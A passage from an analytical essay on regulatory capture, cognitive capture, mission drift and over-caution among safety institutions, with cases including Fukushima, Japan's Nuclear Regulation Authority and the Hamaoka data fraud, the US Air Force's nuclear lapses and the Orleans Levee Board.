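The difference probably lies in what each employer wanted. A defence firm wants lawyers who can win, and a government lawyer shows that she can by winning her cases. A patent applicant gains directly from an examiner's generosity. A nuclear inspector could face either incentive, since a plant operator benefits from lenient inspections but also needs engineers who know the rules well. Neither study shows which motive would be stronger. Banning inspectors from taking industry jobs could drive away the people with the best technical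 knowledge. The risk is probably greatest where an inspector's skills are useful to only two or three employers, all of which she inspects.

### The standard of proof

The legal scholar Richard Posner observed in 1974 that empirical research on capture had not been systematic, and Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the weakness of the evidence has been an open secret ever since. Much of the problem comes from Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits. Nearly every regulation benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some.

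Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more narrowly. An industry captures a regulator when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who claims capture should define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The claimant should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Motive alone is not enough. Carpenter and Moss compare a regulator whose staff socialise with industry managers to a son who quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

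None of the famous American cases clearly meets the test for capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest. Critics widely argued that its restrictions on new airlines harmed the public, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulated industries had generally influenced their regulators heavily. But proof that the airlines' own actions caused the restrictions "remains elusive".

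Writers on the Interstate Commerce Commission often cite as evidence an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it would become increasingly inclined to see things from the railroads' point of view as it grew older. Bernstein quoted the letter, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

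Early radio regulation is an even weaker example of capture. Research by Moss and Jonathan Decker, described in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, undermines some historians' claim that established broadcasters captured it from the beginning and kept new channels out. Radio engineers opposed new channels because they feared interference, manufacturers because existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs because they would lose frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

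Gordon and Hafer's nuclear study gives better evidence of intent than most, because political spending is deliberate, but it doesn't show that the public lost anything. The patent study found evidence of weaker patents, which suggests a public loss, but examiners may have been trying to please firms that never asked for leniency.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, and prefer this to the loose accusations they consider more common. Their standard is reasonable for scholars, and for anyone who wants to abolish an agency because an industry controls it, but it is too demanding for a legislature deciding whether to send in auditors. People who trade favours try to leave no record, and a guardian's leniency may do no visible harm for decades. A committee that knows inspectors have become more lenient with the largest donors' plants has enough reason to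 investigate.

Proof of capture alone would also not justify abolishing a guardian. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and strong if it is not. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and its yearly probability is 1 in 50 without a regulator, 1 in 500 with a good one and 1 in 200 with a partly captured one. The expected yearly losses are then $200 million, $20 million and $50 million. Capture costs the public $30 million a year, but abolition would cost it another $150 million a year. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise warns against concluding from Stigler's work that regulation always does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

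The calculation changes if the captured regulator prevents a better one from being created. Olney did not want the railroads to destroy the commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". If a weak nuclear inspectorate persuades voters that the industry is already supervised, they lose the stricter inspectorate they would otherwise have demanded, and the $50 million a year should be compared with the $20 million that the stricter one would have achieved.

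## Cognitive capture: regulators who adopt the industry's view

Cognitive capture, also called cultural capture, occurs when regulators come to share an industry's assumptions without any exchange of favours. A nuclear regulator who wants nothing from a company can still decide in its favour every time if she has come to see reactors the way its engineers do. Engstrom (2013) described cognitive capture as a "creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasted it with the classic account, which attributes capture to unequal stakes and organisation.

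Rewards for honest reporting, like those in Laffont and Tirole's model, do little against cognitive capture. An inspector who sincerely thinks a cracked pipe is harmless doesn't know she is withholding anything, so she leaves the crack out of her report with a clear conscience. The pride in her work that would make her refuse a bribe doesn't prevent this.

### How beliefs shift without a deal

The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American regulators went along with financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) proposes three mechanisms. As ProMarket summarises them, regulators more readily adopt positions that come from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they have personal relationships with.

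Shared background, professional status and personal relationships could easily influence regulators at a nuclear plant. The inspector and the plant's engineers may have studied in the same university department, while a resident who objects to the plant may have no engineering degree. The company's seismologist may be better known in the field than anyone at the agency. An inspector who works beside the same people every day will find it awkward to tell them that their work is unsafe, and more natural to accept their explanation.

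In a working paper for the Dutch central bank, Veltrop and a co-author found that financial supervisors who identified with the financial sector performed their tasks worse. The effect was weaker among those who identified strongly with their own profession as supervisors. This suggests that an agency can protect itself by encouraging its staff to take pride in supervision as a profession, though a link between attitudes and performance does not show which came first.

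Regulators also depend on the industry for data and models, which can mislead even an official who feels no loyalty to it. Suppose a company has ten studies of a safety valve, five reassuring and five worrying, and submits only the reassuring ones. An inspector starts with an even chance that the valve is safe, and each reassuring result is twice as likely if the valve is safe as if it is not. Reasoning correctly from the five studies she sees, she comes to share the company's opinion and is about 97% sure the valve is safe. If the worrying studies are equally strong in the other direction, seeing all ten would have left her at 50%.

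A company can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that interest groups can gain control of American rule-making through the volume of information they submit. Neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter this information, so participants do best to submit too much rather than too little. A residents' group with one part-time lawyer cannot answer 5,000 pages of engineering comments. The agency's staff must deal with those comments, and may end up considering only the questions that the company chose to raise.

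### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia

Much of the writing on cognitive capture infers regulators' beliefs from their decisions, but Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, asked Australian nursing-home inspectors about their attitudes directly. They found three distinct attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement.

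Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But past jobs did not predict whether inspectors identified or sympathised with the industry. Those attitudes were more common among inspectors who hoped to work there later. This makes it hard to separate cognitive capture from the exchange of favours, since ambition may have made these inspectors sympathetic without any conscious bargain. Inspectors who already liked the industry may also have been more inclined to look for a job there.

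The effects were weak, and when Makkai and Braithwaite compared attitudes over time, they did not find that inspectors' captured attitudes lasted. If the same is true elsewhere, an agency need not dismiss inspectors who sympathize with the industry, because new circumstances may be enough to change their views.

Nuclear inspectors might not recover so easily from adopting the industry's view, because an inspector who wrongly accepts a company's estimate of earthquake risk sees no bedsores or angry relatives that would reveal her mistake. The study also measured what inspectors thought, which may differ from what they did.

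### Japan before Fukushima

Until 2012 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

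Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made, blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its account of the regulators focused largely on how much less they knew than the utilities. It found that this gap had reversed their relationship, leaving NISA, the nuclear regulator, dependent on the companies it was supposed to control.

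The parliamentary commission gave an example from the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, which later destroyed Fukushima Daiichi. The Nuclear Safety Commission concluded that they need not, because such a loss was too unlikely, and asked the utilities to draft the reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

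From 2002 TEPCO assumed that no tsunami at the plant would exceed 5.7 metres, using a method from a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers on which many members worked for utilities. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. NISA and TEPCO then received a series of warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | The government's earthquake research headquarters put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima, at about 20% in 30 years | NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect on its plants. TEPCO resisted and NISA dropped the request, as later lawsuits revealed |
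| 2006 | A study group of regulators and utilities learned that a wave one metre above ground level could cut off all power at one of the plant's reactors | NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions |
| March 2008 | A TEPCO subsidiary used the 2002 forecast to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres | TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the method. They gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011 |
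| June 2009 | The geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a NISA panel that TEPCO had neglected the great Jogan tsunami of 869 | NISA accepted TEPCO's interim earthquake review the next month and left tsunamis for later |
| September 2009 | TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami like that of 869 could reach about 9 metres | NISA ordered no new defences |

Four days after TEPCO handed over the 15.7-metre figure, the tsunami flooded the ground around the oldest reactors up to about 15 metres above sea level.

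NISA's officials had heard several warnings of a large tsunami, so they could not have believed one was impossible. They seem to have shared the utilities' view that the danger was too remote and uncertain to require expensive changes soon. But they also had reasons to want that view to be true. The parliamentary commission found that regulators and operators alike worried that new requirements would force closures and help people who were suing to stop the plants. Some officials could also expect jobs in the industry. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions are always overdetermined, and NISA's delay is a good example, since beliefs, convenience and careers all favoured it.

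NISA had some reason to wait, because seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court also held that the state was not liable to people who had fled the accident. The majority, with one judge dissenting, reasoned that the real tsunami was so much larger than the forecast one that defences built for the forecast would probably have failed. But scientific doubt did not justify leaving emergency generators and switchboards in basements while the forecast was studied. NISA could have asked for watertight doors in the meantime.

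### The successor regulator

In September 2012 the government replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission outside the economy ministry. A new rule limited its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The NRA applied stricter standards to existing plants as well as new ones, and made its dealings with operators far more visible. For example, its commissioners have held regular discussions with utilities' chief executives since 2014, and the NRA's minutes (2021) record one with Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant in central Japan.

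The NRA has often disappointed the industry, which suggests that it does not simply share the utilities' view. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it did not lift the ban until late 2023. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The plant's owner had earlier altered a document in the safety review without telling the NRA. According to AP (2026), only 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors were running in January 2026.

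The vote by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) on reactor lifetimes gave critics better grounds for suspicion. Japanese law had limited reactors to 40 years, with one extension of up to 20, and the government wanted to stop counting the years that reactors had spent shut down. On 13 February 2023 the NRA voted 4 to 1 for a new inspection system that allowed for this change, with checks after 30 years of operation and at least every ten years after that. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, objecting that the change was not based on any new scientific finding and did not make plants safer. The majority held that the government should decide how long reactors may run, while the NRA decides whether each one is safe.

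This is a defensible division of labour, but two members of the majority complained that the decision was rushed, and NRA officials had met economy ministry officials several times to discuss the matter before the commissioners took it up. The pressure seems to have come mainly from the government's energy policy, so the vote is weak evidence that the commissioners had adopted the industry's beliefs.

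The Hamaoka affair is more damaging, although it revealed a different weakness. The plant stands above the expected source of a future great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. In September 2023, after more than nine years of review, the NRA approved a figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that the company might have used data other than what it had presented, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The NRA suspended the review that December and scrapped it in January 2026.

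Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had first chosen the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average. The committee examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208.

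Staff who felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart had begun the falsification by 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The fraud continued even after the NRA began investigating, according to the regulator's secretariat, cited in Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations.

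Nothing in this record shows that the NRA's reviewers sympathised with Chubu. According to the NRA's minutes, Ishiwatari, the commissioner who had voted against longer reactor lifetimes, led a review meeting with the company on 29 September 2023. At least 12 people attended for Chubu and eight for the NRA. Even an independent-minded geologist could not spot the fraud in the file, because 20 waves picked to surround a preferred one look much like 20 picked honestly. For those nine years, the NRA's check on Hamaoka's earthquake estimate did not work. The NRA could have detected the fraud only by tracing the data to their origin or running its own simulations.

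At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the Communist member Kotaro Tatsumi said that Chubu had feared such independent checks more than anything else. He said the lawyers' report stated that some of the misconduct would not have happened if the NRA had carried out such checks. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that the NRA would not run its own analyses but was considering a rule requiring operators to keep important data traceable. The source for this exchange is *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, which opposes nuclear power.

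Yamanaka's refusal is hard to justify on grounds of cost. Suppose a quarter of a utility's assessments are improper, and re-running an improper one exposes it only one time in four. Re-running 40 assessments chosen at random would still have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one. Traceable data would make such checks easier, but would not deter anyone if the regulator never carried them out.

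It is unclear how much the fraud lowered the estimate, and Chubu could not determine this in its own report of March 2026. Yamanaka cited 10 to 20%. Shimbun Akahata reported in December that Tatsumi objected that this was one case, neither the average nor the extreme, and accused him of playing down the fraud. Yamanaka had called the fabrication outrageous in January, and Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories. The NRA has treated Chubu severely, but by early December 2026 it had not agreed to end the dependence that let the fraud succeed.

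### Telling capture from learning

Regulators sometimes agree with an industry because the industry is right. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Engineers outside the agency, including some who worked for reactor makers, explained that too little oxygen could collect there for an explosion, and the agency's experts rightly changed their minds. Contact with industry can have other benefits, including better compliance (Reiss 2012).

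Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, said the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, in which regulators act on their own views about the world. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires deliberate action by the industry, is even harder to meet when nobody intended to change regulators' minds.

A useful check is whether people with the same data but no contact with the company reach the same conclusion. In the hydrogen case, any competent chemist could verify the argument. In 2002, by contrast, the government's own earthquake experts had published the opposite view, and NISA gave up its request before anyone had done the calculation. A regulator that has learned something can name the evidence that changed its mind, and should welcome an easy test that might change it back.

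The direction of the changes is also informative. If honest revisions were equally likely to go either way, a regulator that revised ten technical judgements in a decade would favour the industry in all ten only about once in a thousand times. An unbiased regulator would probably do so more often than that, because companies challenge the rules they think are too strict and keep quiet about the ones that are too lax, so it mostly hears good arguments for relaxing its rules. A fairer test is how the regulator responds to questions from outsiders, such as those Okamura raised in 2009.

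An agency could also test its own inspectors by giving the same plant records, without the company's name, to an inspector who has been assigned to the plant for six years and to one who has never visited. If the long-serving inspector is consistently more lenient, the agency should ask her why. She may know something about the plant that she can explain and the newcomer can check. If she can only say that the plant's staff are reliable people, the agency has a reason to move her, whatever it decides about staff rotation in general.

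Nobody could have applied such a test to the NRA's agreement with Chubu in 2023, because the NRA had no earthquake estimate of its own to compare with the company's 1,200 gal.

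## Secondary missions and the loss of the main one

Chubu's staff set out to deceive the NRA. Other work can also cause a guardian to drift from its main mission, even when no outsider is trying to mislead or influence it.

Many institutions that guard against disaster have several tasks, and prevention is usually the least visible. An official who runs an airport can point to new flights, while one who maintains a levee has nothing comparable to show. Suppose a board spends $100 million a year, half on flood protection and half on other businesses, and each year moves 3% of the remaining flood money to the businesses. No single change would alarm anyone, but after 20 years flood protection would get only about $27 million.

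Standards can slip in the same gradual way. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttles had returned safely, so engineers and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In her 1996 book on the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart a little from a standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard. She found that most of those involved believed they were following the rules. Staff at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio likewise grew used to deposits of boric acid while the acid was eating into the reactor's lid.

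### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a nuclear power industry and also to protect the public from its hazards. (The IAEA has a similar double mandate.)

An early conflict came in 1956, when the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission allowed a group of utilities to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its advisory committee on reactor safety had doubts about the design. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff, but both still answered to the same commissioners. Later in the decade, utilities ordered much larger reactors, whose safety depended heavily on emergency cooling. The commission's reactor development division was more interested in the breeder, a new type of reactor, and researchers working on the safety of ordinary reactors complained that they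 were short of money.

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, and most of the water escaped through the simulated break before it could cool the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules anyway and opened public hearings on them in January 1972. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules, which showed the public the conflict between the commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it. James Schlesinger, the economist who had become chairman in 1971, had already told the industry that the commission should be a referee and would no longer fight the industry's battles.

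Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because of this criticism and partly because it wanted a stronger energy research agency after the oil embargo of 1973. The split ended the conflict among the commissioners at once, but the NRC inherited most of the old regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded in 1979 that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

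### The Air Force after the Cold War

During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command controlled the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles and trained its crews mainly for nuclear war. After the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War of 1991, the Air Force wanted bombers that could fight conventional wars. It dissolved the command in June 1992 and divided its forces among three other commands, none of which focused mainly on nuclear weapons.

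Two official inquiries traced what happened next. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) came from a panel under Larry Welch, a retired general who had once led Strategic Air Command. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008) came from the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, chaired by James Schlesinger, by then a former defense secretary.

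In 1992, 10 of a bomber crew's 12 training missions were nuclear. By 2006, crews commonly arrived at their new units certified only for conventional weapons. Crews and weapons handlers told Welch's panel that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. In the late Cold War a four-star general ran the nuclear force, but by 2007 the most senior officer at US Strategic Command whose daily work was nuclear held a rank equivalent to lieutenant colonel. Bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted at rates 1 to 14% lower than those without it. An officer who is 10% less likely than her peers to win each of three promotions is about 73% as likely to win all three. Fewer of the generals who set future budgets will then know the nuclear work.

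Inspections weakened too. Strategic Air Command's inspectors used to arrive unannounced, but in the decade before 2008 the Air Force began publishing nearly all its inspection dates, so units prepared hard and then relaxed. Welch told the Senate that inspections had also narrowed in scope until they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

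On 30 August 2007, a B-52 was due to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing, from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Staff at Minot had swapped one set of six for another but had not updated the worksheets that crews used each day, so a crew took out the original set, which still had its nuclear warheads. Four groups in turn should have checked which payload the missiles carried, and none did so properly. The aircrew inspected only the set without warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, and the armed missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

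Welch's panel found that the checks had eroded over years. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer during it. Some crews did not think that "verify" meant they had to look. Placards and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but Minot had come to use only a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required signatures for missile warheads.

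Nobody noticed the skipped checks because they did harm only when someone had also taken out the wrong missiles. If each of four crews independently misses a warhead once in 100 tries, all four will miss it once in 100 million. If each instead skips the check half the time, all four will miss it about once in 16. If someone takes out the wrong missiles once in 200 movements, armed missiles will then leave the base unnoticed about once in 3,200 movements, and the rest will make the shortcuts seem safe.

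Besides the Minot flight, the Air Force made a similar mistake with nuclear missile parts. In 1995 it closed its specialised depot for nuclear parts and moved about 12,000 items into an ordinary supply system. In 2006 that system sent four nose-section assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries, and the Air Force did not get them back until March 2008. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Second Bite* recounts.

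Schlesinger's task force blamed both inattention and deliberate budget choices. It reported that funding for strategic forces had fallen by about 65% in real terms between 1990 and 2007. The number of deployed warheads was due to fall further, by about 75% by 2012, but the Air Force had retired only seven of its 20 types of nuclear system, so funding per type had fallen by nearly half. Each type needs its own trained people and spare parts.

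The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that the task force's recommendations went beyond fixing the failures and into advocacy about which nuclear weapons the country should keep. The Air Force drifts from its mission if it keeps nuclear weapons but stops looking after them, not if it carries out a government's legitimate decision to give them a smaller role. The evidence from Minot supports the charge of neglect regardless of how many weapons America needs.

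In 1995, a joint advisory committee had already warned the Defense Department that the remaining nuclear experience in bomber units would not last long unless commanders deliberately renewed it.

### What the repairs did

In 2009 and 2010, the Air Force put its bombers and long-range missiles under one new command, Global Strike Command, much as Schlesinger had recommended. Inspections increased so sharply that by 2011 the Defense Science Board was recommending fewer, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*.

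In April 2013, a panel led by Welch called the nuclear force professional and disciplined, and the Air Force's top general told colleagues that Welch saw no sign of a larger hidden problem. That same month, the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot, according to *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014). In January 2014, investigators looking into illegal drug use found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. The inquiry substantiated misconduct allegations against 79 officers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), and the Air Force removed nine mid-level commanders there.

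The Defense Department asked Welch to investigate again, this time with a retired admiral, John Harvey. Their review (Department of Defense, 2014) found that a test meant to show whether officers could do the job had come to determine their careers. The officers did not think it measured anything important. Missile crews spent about eight shifts a month in underground control centres, while classroom instructors spent two, so the best officers worked hard to get off crew duty. Many expected to leave missiles altogether after one tour.

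Welch and Harvey reported that the improvements after 2007 were real but that leaders' attention soon waned. Shortages continued, and three missile bases had to share one maintenance tool, according to The Daily Signal. The review's main criticism was that no leader with enough authority was clearly responsible for the nuclear mission.

The worst scandal of 2014, at Malmstrom, is hard to attribute to secondary missions because it happened in the missile force. In 2008, Welch's panel had found that force tightly focused on its nuclear task, with no conventional wars to distract it, while the bomber force had drifted. Missile officers had only one mission, but the rest of the Air Force gave them little reason to think it was worth a career.

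### The Orleans Levee Board

Louisiana created the Orleans Levee District in 1879 to protect New Orleans from floods. The federal Army Corps of Engineers designed and built the modern hurricane defences, and the district maintained them. It was the only levee district in the state that could also run businesses. By 2005 its board was responsible for an airport and two marinas, and it leased a dock to a riverboat casino and premises to restaurants and a karate club.

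In its chapter *Levees*, the Senate's inquiry into Hurricane Katrina reported that the minutes of the Orleans Levee District's board showed more time spent discussing the district's businesses than its flood defences. In the year to June 2005, the district took in $14 million from these businesses and more than $24 million from property taxes. Its emergency centre was at the airport, outside the levees, and had flooded in a hurricane in 1998. The district's chief engineer said there was never money to move it, but in 2003 the board spent $2.4 million repairing a fountain. The board also knew that one levee was about three feet too low. It had previously paid for repairs and then sought reimbursement, but this time it wrote to Congress for money.

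In June 2005 the district had $21 million in unallocated general funds and another $13 million reserved for levee improvements, so it was not short of money. The businesses had taken up the board's time, and its members had stopped treating the levees as their own responsibility.

Federal rules required the district to inspect its levees at least every 90 days. In testimony, its former president, James Huey, described an inspection that began with coffee and beignets and included a nice lunch, with news cameras following. Investigators quoted him in *Hurricane Katrina*, their slides for a Senate hearing in December 2005. He mentioned the Corps' colonel, so he was probably describing the annual joint tour, and his account gives little information about maintenance staff's work during the rest of the year. Levees.org, a campaign group that blames the Corps for the flood, says in its *Frequently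 Asked Questions* that it is a myth that the board inspected for only a few hours a year before lunch.

After Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, rescuers had to fetch district staff from the flooded emergency centre, mostly by boat, before the staff could survey the damage. But most of the blame for the broken canal walls lies with the Corps, which designed them. At two canals, the walls gave way before the water reached the top. In 2006, a team of engineers funded by the National Science Foundation had partly blamed the levee board because it had opposed gates at the canal mouths. Two of the team's leaders, Raymond Seed and David Rogers, withdrew that finding in a later paper, according to Levees.org's *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*. *Study Corps decisions not Orleans Levee Board doomed canal walls in Katrina* (2018) reports that Rogers said they had been misinformed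 about a dispute between local agencies. An engineer from Levees.org co-wrote the retraction, but Seed and Rogers had no obvious reason to withdraw their own finding unless they thought it wrong.

The flood exposed the board's drift without having been caused by it. Sound canal walls might have hidden that drift for decades more.

In 2006 Louisiana's voters approved a constitutional amendment that put the area's levee districts under two regional flood authorities and reserved most board seats for engineers and other professionals. The state moved the Orleans airport and marinas to separate management, which removed the distractions, but the authorities still faced political pressure. In 2013 the eastern authority sued 97 oil and gas companies over damage to the wetlands that weaken storm surges before they reach the levees. Governor Bobby Jindal opposed the suit and replaced members who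 had supported it, and federal courts later dismissed the case.

### Do single-purpose bodies do better?

A body with one task cannot neglect it for another, and its leaders cannot point to successes elsewhere. But when politicians lose interest in the task, the body has no other work to justify its budget. Strategic Air Command had a clear purpose and strong advocates, and the Air Force dissolved it within a year of the Soviet collapse. No one has compared the budgets of single-purpose and multi-purpose guardians over several decades, so these cases can only suggest an answer.

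The US Navy faced the same loss of interest in nuclear weapons and also fought conventional wars, but it kept the office that manages its submarine missiles almost unchanged, under a rear admiral. Schlesinger's second report found that the Navy had maintained credible stewardship while attention declined across the rest of the Defense Department, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). The Navy had its own cheating case in 2014, among sailors at a reactor training unit. Still, its experience suggests that a low-profile task can survive inside a large organization if a senior officer works on nothing else and controls its budget.

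That arrangement would not have been enough for the Atomic Energy Commission, because its two jobs conflicted. A safety official who delayed a reactor made the promotional staff's job harder, and the same commissioners had to choose between safety and promotion. When tasks conflict like this, a separate body is worth the risk to its budget. A protected budget and a full-time head may be enough when tasks only compete for time, as at the levee board.

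Some secondary tasks help an institution with its main one. A flood agency that also runs the city's drainage pumps learns after every heavy rain whether its staff turn up and its machines start. In New Orleans, the levee board's secondary tasks included the casino lease, but another agency ran the pumps.

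## Over-caution and slow procedure

The Orleans Levee Board gave its main task too little attention. A safety regulator can fail in the opposite way, by being so cautious that the public loses more from delays than it gains in protection.

### Why officials lean towards refusal

When a regulator approves something harmful, people can see the victims and find the official who signed the approval, but the victims of a delay in approving something useful are hard to identify. If a patient dies while a drug for her illness is still under review, her family blames the illness. If a reactor opens two years late, a coal plant may run for two more years, and no doctor can tell which lung patients downwind would otherwise have stayed healthy.

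Suppose a regulator must either approve a new reactor now or study it for two more years. The design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would cause a $20 billion accident, and the extra study would halve that chance, which is worth $10 million on average. But the delay would cost the public $200 million in dirtier and more expensive electricity. Anyone who counted both costs in full would approve the reactor now.

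The officials expect blame for the whole accident but hear few complaints about the delay. Call the chance of a flaw p, the share of that chance the study would remove r, the cost of the accident L, the cost of the delay D, and the share of the delay's cost that officials take into account w. They will order the study if

p·r·L > w·D

If w is 2%, officials treat the delay as if it cost only $4 million, so they order the study. They would do the same for any design with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of a flaw, although the study is worth its cost to the public only when that chance is above 1 in 50. Officials who counted more than 5% of the delay's cost would have approved this reactor. Because w is hard to measure, the example shows only the direction in which a regulator is likely to err.

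Experience does little to correct over-caution. An accident leads to an inquiry, which usually recommends more checks. Because a needless delay seldom leads to an inquiry, agencies rarely learn when to drop a check.

This bias favours leaving things as they are, which is not always safe. When a reactor is already running, the cost of caution is easy to see, because a shutdown order immediately costs a particular company money. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks at Davis-Besse, the plant whose workers had grown used to acid deposits, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten through one part of the reactor's lid, down to its thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's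 finances had largely driven the agency's decision.

### When rules become ends in themselves

Officials can also become over-cautious without any fear of blame. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described how in an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A large organization needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to be devoted to its rules. To be sure they obey, it encourages more devotion than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Staff then come to value the rules for themselves, forget what they are for, and apply them even to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

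Career incentives reinforce the habit, because promotion by seniority and a secure pension reward people who avoid irregularities. Merton thought these incentives produced timidity and conservatism as well as discipline. He also thought officials took pride in their craft and resisted changes to routines they had mastered.

Merton's example of goal displacement was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. The anecdote shows that goal displacement can happen, but Merton offered no measure of how common it is.

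Safety regulators seem especially prone to relying too much on procedure, because it is hard to observe how safe a plant is but easy to check whether a reviewer followed the guidance. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that promotes new reactors, brought together former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report that participants complained of too much reliance on guidance and too little on engineering judgement. Since 2007 the NRC has tried to integrate estimates of risk into its decisions, so that reviewers spend most effort on the most likely and most severe accidents. But its interpretation of this approach has changed, and some staff still use the older one of checking a design against fixed requirements.

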